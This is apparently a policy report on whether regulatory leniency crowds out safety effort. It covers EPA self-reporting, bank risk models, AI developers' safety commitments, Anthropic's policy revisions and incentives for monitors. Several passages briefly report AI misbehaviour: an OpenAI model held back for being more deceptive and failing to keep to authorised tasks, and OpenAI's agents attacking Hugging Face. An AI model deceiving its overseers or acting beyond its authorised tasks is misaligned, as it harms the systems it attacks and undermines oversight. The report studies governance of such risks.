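The US Environmental Protection Agency requires more than a promise before it reduces a fine. A company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid most of the fine. If it found the violation through systematic audits, it can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed a similar arrangement for AI developers.

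Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that companies that reported their own violations behaved better afterwards, on average. Regulators also inspected them less. But the improvement came from companies that already had good records. *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, a summary for managers in strategy+business, concludes that self-policing is unlikely to help a company with a history of violations.

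In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used a decade of data on American factories covered by the Clean Air Act to study when companies carry out a commitment to police themselves. Companies were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Companies with poor records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

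Companies were also more likely to keep a commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. This fits poorly with the economic models in which a strong enough threat produces a good agreement. One explanation, in line with Glachant's model of unenforceable agreements, is that a company that signs only to escape a penalty has little interest in keeping the commitment. General inspection, however, continues after the company has signed.

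Self-reporting to the EPA comes closer to crowding in, where leniency increases companies' own effort, than hospital mergers, early drug approvals, Responsible Care or banks' risk models do. Companies with good records got lighter treatment and did better. However, they may have had better managers and improved anyway, which researchers can never completely rule out when companies volunteer. Among companies with poor records, the credit led to no measurable improvement.

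The EPA's programme therefore works best for the companies that need it least. It can still be useful, because inspectors who spend less time on careful companies can spend more on careless ones. It fails if the regulator also inspects careless companies less because they have made the same commitment.

### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders rather than depositors bear the losses when borrowers fail to repay. Capital is expensive, so banks want to hold less of it. Until the mid-2000s, the rules set capital requirements mainly by broad category of borrower. Then Basel II, a set of international standards, allowed banks to estimate the risk of each loan with their own models, subject to their supervisors' approval.

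The bank's promise was that its estimates would be accurate, and its credit was a lower capital requirement if they came out low. Under the international formula for company loans, with standard assumptions about losses and repayment dates, a portfolio of €100 million needs the following capital:

| Share of borrowers that the bank expects to default each year | Capital required |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |
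| 1% | €7.4 million |
| 1.5% | €8.4 million |
| 2% | €9.2 million |

A bank that reports 1% when the truth is 2% therefore saves €1.8 million of capital on every €100 million it lends.

German banks moved their loans to the new model-based system in stages, so for several years some loans remained under the old rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) compared the two groups of loans in *The limits of model-based regulation*.

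Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Where a model predicted that 10 of every 1,000 borrowers would default, 15 to 20 did. Loans made under the models also defaulted more often and lost more money than loans made under the old rules, yet had lower capital requirements. The financial crisis began soon after the change and could explain why forecasts were too optimistic, but it affected both groups of loans, so it does not easily explain the difference between them.

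Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they made under the models, so they seem to have known that these loans were riskier, even though the estimates they gave their supervisors did not reflect it. This suggests that the models' optimism was not an honest error.

The banks probably spent more on risk management, because they had to hire specialists and collect years of data to use the models at all. But their lending got worse. A regulator who judged their effort by counting risk managers or examining the quality of the software would have thought the reform a success.

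Behn and colleagues report that large banks gained the most, since their capital requirements fell and they lent more at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted models. Regulatory credit that depends on an expensive measurement system can therefore shift business to the companies that can afford the system, whether or not they are safer.

After the financial crisis, the Basel III international standards kept banks' own risk models but surrounded them with more rules. Behn and colleagues doubted that this would make banks safer and argued for simpler, more transparent rules. In 2017 the committee of supervisors that writes the standards took a step in that direction by adding a floor, which stops a bank's capital requirement from falling below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give, however safe its models make its loans appear. A bank can still underestimate its risks, but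 the floor limits what it gains by doing so.

### When measurement and inspection helped

Who produces a figure and whether anyone else checks it seem to matter more than whether regulators can measure what was promised. The cases only partly support the idea that measurable promises work, since banks reported their default rates wrongly even though default rates are easy to measure.

| Promise | Who produced the figure | Result |
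| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefis's revenue cap | The hospital, with a monitor appointed by the state | Prices kept pace with similar hospitals until the cap ended |
| Ballad's community spending | Ballad, with two state monitors who could reject items | Ahead of schedule in five of six areas |
| Ballad's quality of care | Ballad, which long got full marks for reporting any value | Better than 2017 on ten measures, worse on seven |
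| Responsible Care's codes | The members, at first without penalties | No faster improvement than at other companies |
| German banks' default estimates | The banks' own models | Too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points |

Spending is the easiest of these promises to check, and the one Ballad kept best. The benefit to patients is less clear. A regulator can secure $11 million for public health programmes, as Tennessee did, without any improvement beyond what other counties achieved.

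The evidence for continued inspection is somewhat stronger. Prices at Mission, Benefis and Southern Maine all rose sharply once the certificates ended, and Short and Toffel found more follow-through where regulators were watching closely. None of this evidence is experimental. States chose which hospitals to release from supervision, and in two of the three cases the hospitals had lobbied for it, presumably because they expected to benefit. But it would be a strange coincidence if prices rose for unrelated reasons just when supervision ended in all three cases.

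### Where AI is different

In one respect, these cases overstate the risk of leniency toward AI developers. The hospital certificates removed the hospitals' main competitors, which gives a company a reason to charge more and try less, whatever it has promised. It is impossible to separate the effect of the leniency on Ballad's performance from the effect of its monopoly. An AI developer that receives a reduced fine or a liability shield still has rivals, and its customers can leave. Only a developer allowed to merge with another would be in a position close to Ballad's.

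We also know much more about what drug companies would have done without credit. Without accelerated approval, they could not have sold the drug until they finished the trial. AI developers in the United States can generally release a model without anyone's approval, so credit does not give them a new source of income that a later test could take away. They therefore have less to gain than drug companies from delaying the test, but nobody knows how much testing they would have done without the credit.

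AI is also harder to supervise than banking because serious AI accidents are too rare to expose a wrong risk estimate the way loan defaults can. A bank with 10,000 loans and a predicted default rate of 1% expects about 100 defaults a year. If 150 or 200 borrowers default in an ordinary year, chance is an unlikely explanation. Behn and colleagues could catch the banks' underestimates because loans default often.

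King and Lenox could compare members of the voluntary programme with non-members because American factories in both groups have to report their toxic emissions to a public register. AI developers do not have to publish what they spend on safety. A researcher who wanted to repeat the study with them would find plenty of promises, but almost no data on the effort of companies that had made none. There are also too few leading developers for the kind of comparison that is possible with hundreds of chemical plants.

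Evidence also becomes outdated faster for AI than for drugs. A confirmatory trial that finishes five years late can still help doctors decide whether to prescribe the drug, because the drug has not changed. AI developers replace their leading models within months. If an outside evaluation arrives a year after a developer promised it, the developer may have stopped selling the model it describes and replaced it with a more capable one.

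## Have AI developers kept their promises, and did credit change their effort?

AI developers have kept some of their safety promises and rewritten others, and outsiders cannot judge many of the rest. The most detailed count covers the commitments 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses (external red-teaming) and whether it restricts access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They answered the questions from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 363, and the whole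 team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where most scored zero. The paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, and the gap matches the effect of changing Palantir's score from zero to full marks.

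These scores can be too low, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security may prefer not to describe it. They can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either. Without the four labelling questions, the average falls to about 47%.

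The scores are an even weaker measure of effort. Each question covers only whether a company does something at all, so a company that halved its red team would keep its mark. The automated part of the search also included actions from the start of 2023, although the first companies signed in July, so a company could earn marks for work done before it promised anything. Every company passed the question about reporting what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces. They recommended that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, to clarify whether they had done anything they would not have done anyway.

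The signatories also received no formal credit for their commitments, which they intended to follow until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Biden administration soon added some binding requirements through an executive order, which the next administration rescinded. Even perfect scores would therefore show only how companies treat promises when the government gives them little in return.

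### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists 13 organisations that had published a framework by October 2025. The list includes ten of the 16 original signatories but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

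Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Each might have chosen that month for other reasons, but the promise is the simplest explanation. The timing is some of the best evidence that an AI commitment has changed what companies did. But writing a framework takes far less work than carrying it out, so publishing one is weak evidence about safety effort.

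No comparable scoring of the EU code of practice has appeared, and the Commission has had little time to enforce the rules behind it.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to add stronger safeguards whenever its models reached certain dangerous abilities, and to pause development if the safeguards were not ready. By July 2026 the policy was in its ninth version. Anthropic gives a reason for most revisions, either in a log on its website (Anthropic, 2026) or in the policy's own list of changes.

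| Date | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Frequent rounds left too little time for good tests |
| March 2025 | No more promise to design tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Protection against theft no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse was likelier through tricking a model already on sale |
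| February 2026 | No more implied promise to pause if safeguards fell short | Careless rivals would carry on and set the pace |

Two of these changes came close to when the old rule would have applied. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and in the same update it doubled the interval between tests. In May 2025 it narrowed the theft standard eight days before announcing that it was putting the standard into effect. Anthropic's stated reasons may still be right. The three-day delay was harmless, and a company learns how burdensome a rule is when it has to follow it. But a regulator that had given credit for the earlier versions would have received something slightly different.

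Other revisions tightened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trust that helps oversee the company request an outside review of its risk reports.

#### Dropping the pause

The February 2026 rewrite was the largest. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it. Tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the RAND research institute that called RAND's highest security standard "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition".

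Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states, which the old policy would have required of Anthropic at a later stage.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. They also think the old promise was weaker than many people believed, because since 2024 it had contained an escape clause for cases where a competitor was less careful. Their first reaction was negative, but they came to prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is less forgiving and treats the rewrite as a matter of trust, since the company had abandoned many earlier commitments.

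Williams and Freund mention another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would set off expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful aims. The new policy removed that threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it had promised separately.

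#### What the promise did while it lasted

Anthropic says the policy made it develop stronger safeguards. It built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to meet its standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It put that standard into effect in May 2025. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

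If that is right, a promise raised effort even though no authority gave the company anything in return. The company is judging its own policy, but the claim is plausible because staff who want a safeguard can point to a published rule that bars launching the model without it.

Anthropic has tried to keep this effect with a public list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding. One was to build an internal system that could get past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Finishing early could reflect either hard work or an easy goal. Anthropic had said in advance that it was only moderately confident of succeeding, which is evidence against the goal having been easy.

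### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's escape clause was not unusual. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) explicitly or implicitly considered competitors' models when deciding what safeguards their own models needed. The 2025 versions of four frameworks show how these approaches vary.

| Company | What the framework allowed | Conditions in the clause |
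| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a model of high or critical capability without comparable ones | Confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | Weaker safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
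| Google DeepMind | Lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security | None |
| Meta | Treating a model as critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without it | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that their own safeguards achieve less once a similar model is available without them, because a would-be bomb maker refused by one chatbot can use the other. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable but doubt that companies can apply it well. A developer seldom knows how capable a rival's model is or how well the rival protects it. Many harms also grow with the number of users, so more patients receive dangerous medical advice if two chatbots give it instead of one. Someone may also get further by combining two models than by using either alone.

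Williams and colleagues' larger worry is that the least careful company could set the standard for all. Suppose a developer's framework calls for a safety effort of 8, and a rival releases a comparable model after an effort of 5. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the developer could drop to just above 5. If a third company then releases at 4, the first two could drop again. Each reduction might look small, and the companies making them could truthfully say they were still doing more than the least careful one.

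A developer that used such a clause would have kept its promise while cutting its safety effort by more than a third. A regulator that had given credit for the framework could not punish the developer for breaking a promise, and the rival's release, rather than the credit, would have caused the cut.

Anthropic's new policy instead starts from a lower level and promises to do more if its competitors do. If all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can. It also promises to delay if it has a clear lead. The matching promise resembles the successful strategy in Han and colleagues' race, where developers work safely with partners who also promise to. But that race had two developers, while Anthropic's promise takes effect only if every relevant competitor qualifies, so one company that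 doesn't is enough to release Anthropic from it.

### A threshold the company judges for itself

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company would reach when a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic would then have to take further measures, including projects on unusually strong security, AI-assisted review of records from all its critical development work, and outside review of its risk reports.

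Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR, the outside evaluator, thought this understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had raised an earlier objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February report. It warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research by itself.

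The evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main conclusion, that abilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research.

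On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this claim on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on evidence from its existing models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in its report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

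Anthropic and others could honestly disagree about whether the threshold had been reached. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be running at 1.4 times the old rate, so AI has sped it up by a factor of 2/1.4, or about 1.4. The threshold has been reached if the whole acceleration counts, but not if only AI's share does. METR also wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

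The late declaration may not have reduced safety work much. Anthropic had launched the security projects in April, and it finished the red-teaming system, another measure linked to the threshold, in October. The episode shows more clearly how much outside review depends on access. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the same report, had relied on the internal report alone. For the November assessment, Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes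 of the speed-up could help others go faster.

### OpenAI's conditions, its shelved model and its request for laws

OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case of an AI developer getting something valuable from public authorities in return for agreeing to safety terms. A year later, two events might have tested those terms.

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI therefore gave up at least several weeks of sales of a finished model, which is a costly and visible form of effort.

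The restructuring terms let a safety committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Jain cited the company's own standards, so the decision is not evidence that the committee used this power. OpenAI might have made the same decision without the terms.

The other event was a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged that an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation does not depend on the restructuring agreement, which mainly covers who makes decisions about safety, not how good the safeguards must be. A win for California would therefore not necessarily show that OpenAI had broken the bargain.

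According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI also asked Congress in September for rules that would bind it, requiring independent assessment, incident reports, monitoring for misaligned models and alignment tests that a model must pass before release. It also wanted companies to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. A year earlier, Chris Lehane, who published the proposal, had asked California to treat developers as compliant once they signed the EU code. OpenAI also supported four California bills, two of which the governor had just signed.

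Stanciuc warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and large developers can afford audits more easily than small ones. Still, OpenAI's request for regulation fits badly with the idea that it makes promises only to avoid binding rules. A rule that binds everyone costs OpenAI money but removes the fear of losing customers to a less careful rival. That fear is one reason its own framework had a competitor clause. The request did not commit OpenAI to anything until Congress acted.

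Anthropic voluntarily went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that outside evaluators had begun working inside the company with access similar to employees', and proposes a law requiring all frontier developers to allow this.

### Why the record cannot show what credit did

A broken or weakened promise is evidence of crowding out only if the developer would have done more without the credit. In most of these cases, developers received little or no credit.

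At least three possible explanations fit the dates of Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise equally well. Anthropic cites two of them, competition and the faded threat of a federal law. In the earlier example, the less likely a law was, the weaker the binding promise a developer would accept. If Anthropic dropped its promise because a law had become less likely, that would be a response to leniency but not to credit. Washington had turned against regulation for its own reasons, not because Anthropic had promised anything.

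The third explanation is closest to crowding out. California's safety law took effect in January 2026, and the EU code had been in place since the previous summer. Under both, large developers publish and follow a framework but have much freedom over its content. A company that can satisfy the authorities with a modest document has less reason to keep a demanding one. Anthropic now keeps a separate framework for its legal duties, and it rewrote its voluntary policy less than two months after the California law took effect. But Anthropic has not given this as a reason, and this explanation would be difficult to distinguish from the other two without a similar developer that faced the same rivals but no such laws.

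Developers' safety improvements are as hard to explain as their retreats. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and news of the decision came out a day before the White House accord. The company might have acted out of alarm, to reassure customers, or to look responsible in Washington.

Investors and job applicants can also give companies a reason to work on safety. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst, says in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, "Safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for". Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become more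 interested in the practice. If so, promises can spread between companies without government involvement.

#### Companies that sign are different

Comparing signatories with other companies can hide a drop in effort. Suppose careful developers would make an effort of 9 without any promise and careless ones an effort of 6. Only the careful developers sign a promise of 8, because it requires no extra effort from them, and the credit then lets them relax to 8. Signatories' effort is still 2 higher than the others', although signing reduced it by 1.

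The White House scores show such a gap. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The July group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because its existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction, as it may have been in the chemical industry, where companies with worse problems had more reason to join a respectable programme. Without data from before the promise, a researcher cannot tell the direction of the bias.

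### A comparison that could show it

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to measure how credit affects AI developers' effort. The EU code offers one of the better opportunities to do so. Signing it doesn't change a provider's legal duties, so the credit is the main legal difference between signatories and other providers.

A researcher would compare the change in safety effort at signatories with the change at non-signatories, a method called difference in differences. Economists have used versions of it to study parent companies' liability for pollution and German banks' risk models.

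| Safety effort | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Non-signatories | 6 | 8 | +2 |

Signatories made more effort than non-signatories at both dates, and their effort rose. But if it had followed the non-signatories' trend, it would have reached 10, one more than it did. The estimated effect of the credit is therefore −1, which indicates crowding out. Someone comparing the two groups only in the final year would have concluded that the credit increased effort.

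The method allows the groups to start at different levels but assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the credit, which would be hard to defend here. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine, and OpenAI, a signatory, had to respond more than anyone else. Signatories also react to non-signatories. If a company outside the code weakened its safeguards, the competitor clauses could lead companies inside it to do the same, and the comparison would show no difference even though effort had fallen in both groups.

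There are also too few companies for a reliable comparison. Among the eight large developers whose response to the code is best known, only Meta declined all of it. xAI signed the safety chapter, so it counts as a signatory for this purpose. Even if Meta's effort rose the most, that would happen by chance one time in eight, or 12.5%, and researchers usually want that probability below 5%. If there were 12 companies and four had not signed, the probability of those four showing the four largest increases by chance would be only 1 in 495. Smaller developers could be added to the comparison for the code's copyright and documentation chapters, but the safety chapter concerns only the most powerful models.

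A partial solution is to make comparisons within each company as well. The code covers some safety work, such as evaluating models for severe risks and protecting them against theft, but not all of it. A new competitor or a share offering would probably affect both covered and uncovered work, while the credit depends only on covered work. A researcher could check whether the gap between the two changed more at signatories than at Meta. If a company moved staff from uncovered to covered work, that would distort the result, so the researcher would also have to look at the total across both.

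Effort should be measured by something more direct than a published framework, such as the share of computing power used for safety, the number of safety staff or the number of days that testing delayed a release. Companies only occasionally disclose these figures, as OpenAI did when it revealed how much computing power its monitoring used. The Commission is better placed than an academic to collect them because it can demand documents from both signatories and non-signatories.

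The "before" figures would have to come from early 2025, because companies knew the code's terms and began signing it a year before the Commission could fine anyone. Companies may still have their budgets and computing records from that time, but the models those records cover are already several generations old.

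## What monitoring and remedies keep effort from falling?

A penalty for breaking a promise works if, on average, it costs the developer more than the breach saves. The size needed depends on how often the authority discovers breaches and whether the leniency has already weakened the developer's other reasons to be careful.

### Backing a promise of 9

In the running example, a developer gains 8 from each unit of safety effort, an effort of s costs it s²/2, and it chooses 8. Suppose it promises 9 in return for some credit. If the credit doesn't change its liability, keeping the promise yields 8 × 9 − 9²/2 = 31.5 and stopping at 8 yields 32, so the developer gains 0.5 by breaking the promise. If the credit halves its liability, the developer gains only 5 from each unit of effort. Keeping the promise then yields 4.5 and stopping at 5 yields 12.5, so it gains 8 by breaking the promise.

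To deter the breach, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to be at least as large as that gain.

| Chance of detecting a breach | Penalty needed with liability intact | Penalty needed with liability halved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10 | 160 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 40 |
| 50% | 1 | 16 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 8 |

Halving liability multiplies the necessary penalty by 16, because the gain from a breach grows with the square of the gap between the promise and the effort the developer would choose on its own. At a detection rate of one in five, the penalty has to be 40, while a developer that did no safety work would cause harm of only 60. The detection rate may also fall. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, as saying that "it's harder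 to conduct oversight" of models as they grow more powerful.

Losing the credit is part of the penalty. Suppose the authority restores full liability whenever it catches a breach. A developer that had stopped at 5 would then owe all 30 of the remaining harm instead of 15. That loss of 15 is far less than the 40 needed to deter the breach if the authority catches one in five. The threat would raise effort only to 5.6, and the developer would keep its promise of 9 only if the authority caught at least two breaches in three.

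Suppose the authority instead leaves liability alone and pays the developer 3 for an effort of 9, which the developer must repay if an inspector finds a shortfall. A developer that keeps its promise does as well as it would with its liability halved. The cost to everyone else is also the same, because halving liability at an effort of 9 would leave victims with 3 of uncompensated harm. But a one-in-five chance of repaying the 3 costs the developer 0.6 on average, more than the 0.5 it would save by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise without any further fine. The cheapest safeguard is therefore often to leave liability in place and reward the developer in some other way, such as with a research grant or a faster permit for a data centre, as long as the reward's value doesn't depend on how much harm the developer's models do.

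This advantage shrinks if the developer expected little liability to begin with. If each unit of effort saved it only 1 in expected damages, it would choose an effort of 3. It would then gain 18 by breaking a promise of effort 9, and deterring that would take a penalty of 90 even with no cut in liability.

### Tying credit to the work

An authority can withhold the credit until an inspector has confirmed the work. The developer then has to convince the inspector, whereas an authority that wants to take credit back has to find the breach itself. Inspectors still make mistakes. Suppose they approve 90% of developers that did the work and 50% of those that didn't. Doing the work then raises the chance of a reward by 40 percentage points, so the reward must be at least 1.25 to cover the work's cost of 0.5. One in ten developers that did the work gets nothing. The inspector also sees only conditions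 on the day of the visit, and the credit comes too late for a developer that needs it to pay for the work.

Giving credit in instalments suits promises that take years to carry out. Suppose a promise costs the developer 0.5 a year for four years. If the authority gives all the credit at the start, it has nothing to withhold later. Yearly instalments leave it something to withhold, but the last one has to be large enough to keep the developer to the promise on its own, which means 2.5 at a detection rate of one in five. Once the developer has received it, effort goes back to 8.

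Authorities can withdraw some credit, but doing so can be awkward. Tennessee never penalised Ballad Health for missing its quality targets, and it could hardly have split up the merged hospitals. If credit lapses every year unless the developer shows what it did, official inaction ends the credit instead of extending it. Officials could still renew it out of habit.

A law can also set a minimum for every developer and give credit only for work above it. Suppose the minimum is 8 units of work and each further unit earns the developer 2 in credit. The developer does 10 units and collects 4. With a minimum of 5, it would still do 10 units but collect 10, and the public would give 6 more in credit for work that was going to happen anyway. The authority again has to know roughly how much developers do without credit, and it also has to measure how far each one exceeds the minimum. If it can measure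 only part of the work, the reward may draw effort away from the rest.

Commitments on inputs, such as safety staff or computing power, are easier to check but go out of date as a company grows. Suppose a developer promises a fixed amount of computing power for safety, equal to 20% of its current total, and the total triples every year. The promised amount falls to less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. Promising a share of the total avoids this problem but lets the developer decide what counts as safety work. An AI regulator could guard against other work being relabelled as safety work by setting a spending baseline, as Tennessee and Virginia did for Ballad, if it collected the earlier budgets before giving any credit.

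### The binding network plan of Vodafone and Three

The strongest of these remedies turns the promise into a legal duty with a timetable. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority did this in December 2024, when it cleared the merger of Vodafone and Three, which cut the number of British mobile networks from four to three. The authority expected the merger to raise prices for millions of customers and doubted that the companies would want to spend the £11 billion they had promised for a better network.

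The remedy had two parts. The first was the eight-year network plan, which the competition authority and the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, oversee. The second protected customers while they waited, through the price commitments and set terms for virtual operators, which sell mobile service over another company's network.

Upgraded masts are easy to count, so the penalty needed to deter skipped work can be low. Suppose the merged company could save £1 billion by leaving out the last part of the work. If regulators were certain to notice, a penalty slightly above £1 billion would deter it. If they had only a one-in-five chance of noticing, the penalty would have to be slightly above £5 billion.

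The remedy still has weaknesses. The price commitments can end years before the network is finished, and a plan written in 2024 fixes what the companies must build in the early 2030s, even if that is no longer the best use of the money. The merger took effect in 2025, so it is too early to judge the result.

An AI regulator could copy both parts for a promise such as protecting a model against theft. It could set a deadline for the developer's security system to withstand a hired team's attempt to steal the model's files. Until then, it could require the developer to keep its most capable model out of use or let an outside team monitor it. If that requirement ended as soon as the system passed the test, the developer would have a reason to finish early. The duty would have to specify the test result instead of the equipment, because a list of equipment fixed for eight years would stay in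 force through many generations of models. This approach would not work for a promise to look for unlisted dangers, since nobody can say in advance what a finished search looks like.

### Paying the monitors

All of these designs need a monitor, and how monitors are paid affects how hard they look. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) compared ways for a government to pay private monitors of AI companies. In their game, a monitor can invest in good tools, which cost 1 more and catch 60% of unsafe companies, or save the money and catch none. The companies see which kind of monitor they face and then decide whether to work safely. Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast in the main example but carries a 60% risk of disaster, and companies that are caught must slow down.

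A flat fee doesn't help, because a poor monitor earns the same fee without paying for the tools. So Bova and colleagues looked at two other schemes. Under a bounty, the government pays a monitor only for catching unsafe companies. Under the scheme they call vigilant, it pays every monitor but takes the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. With a payment of 1.2, their formulas give a monitor the following profit.

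| How the companies behave | Bounty, good monitor | Bounty, poor monitor | Vigilant, good monitor | Vigilant, poor monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe only if the monitor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Bounties for catching unsafe companies fail because a good monitor deters unsafe work and then has nobody left to catch. Monitors stop investing in good monitoring, and the companies go back to working unsafely. Under the vigilant scheme, a good monitor keeps its fee when nothing goes wrong, so it has a reason to stay good. But if companies become safe out of habit, poor monitors earn more than good ones, and in the simulations some monitors let their standards slip until unsafe work returned.

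The vigilant scheme depends on the government finding out about breaches that the monitors missed. In the table, it always does so. If it learned of only one missed breach in five, a poor monitor would usually keep its fee, and the payment would have to rise from just over 1 to more than 5 before good tools paid off. Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments also lead monitors to slow companies down where the risk is low, but they accept higher payments where a disaster would do great harm to outsiders, the case that worries AI regulators.

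Real arrangements don't closely match either scheme. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under the White House accord, each company picks and pays its own auditor, and the government has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring one. An auditor that finds a serious problem may lose next year's contract, so it has a financial reason not to look too hard.

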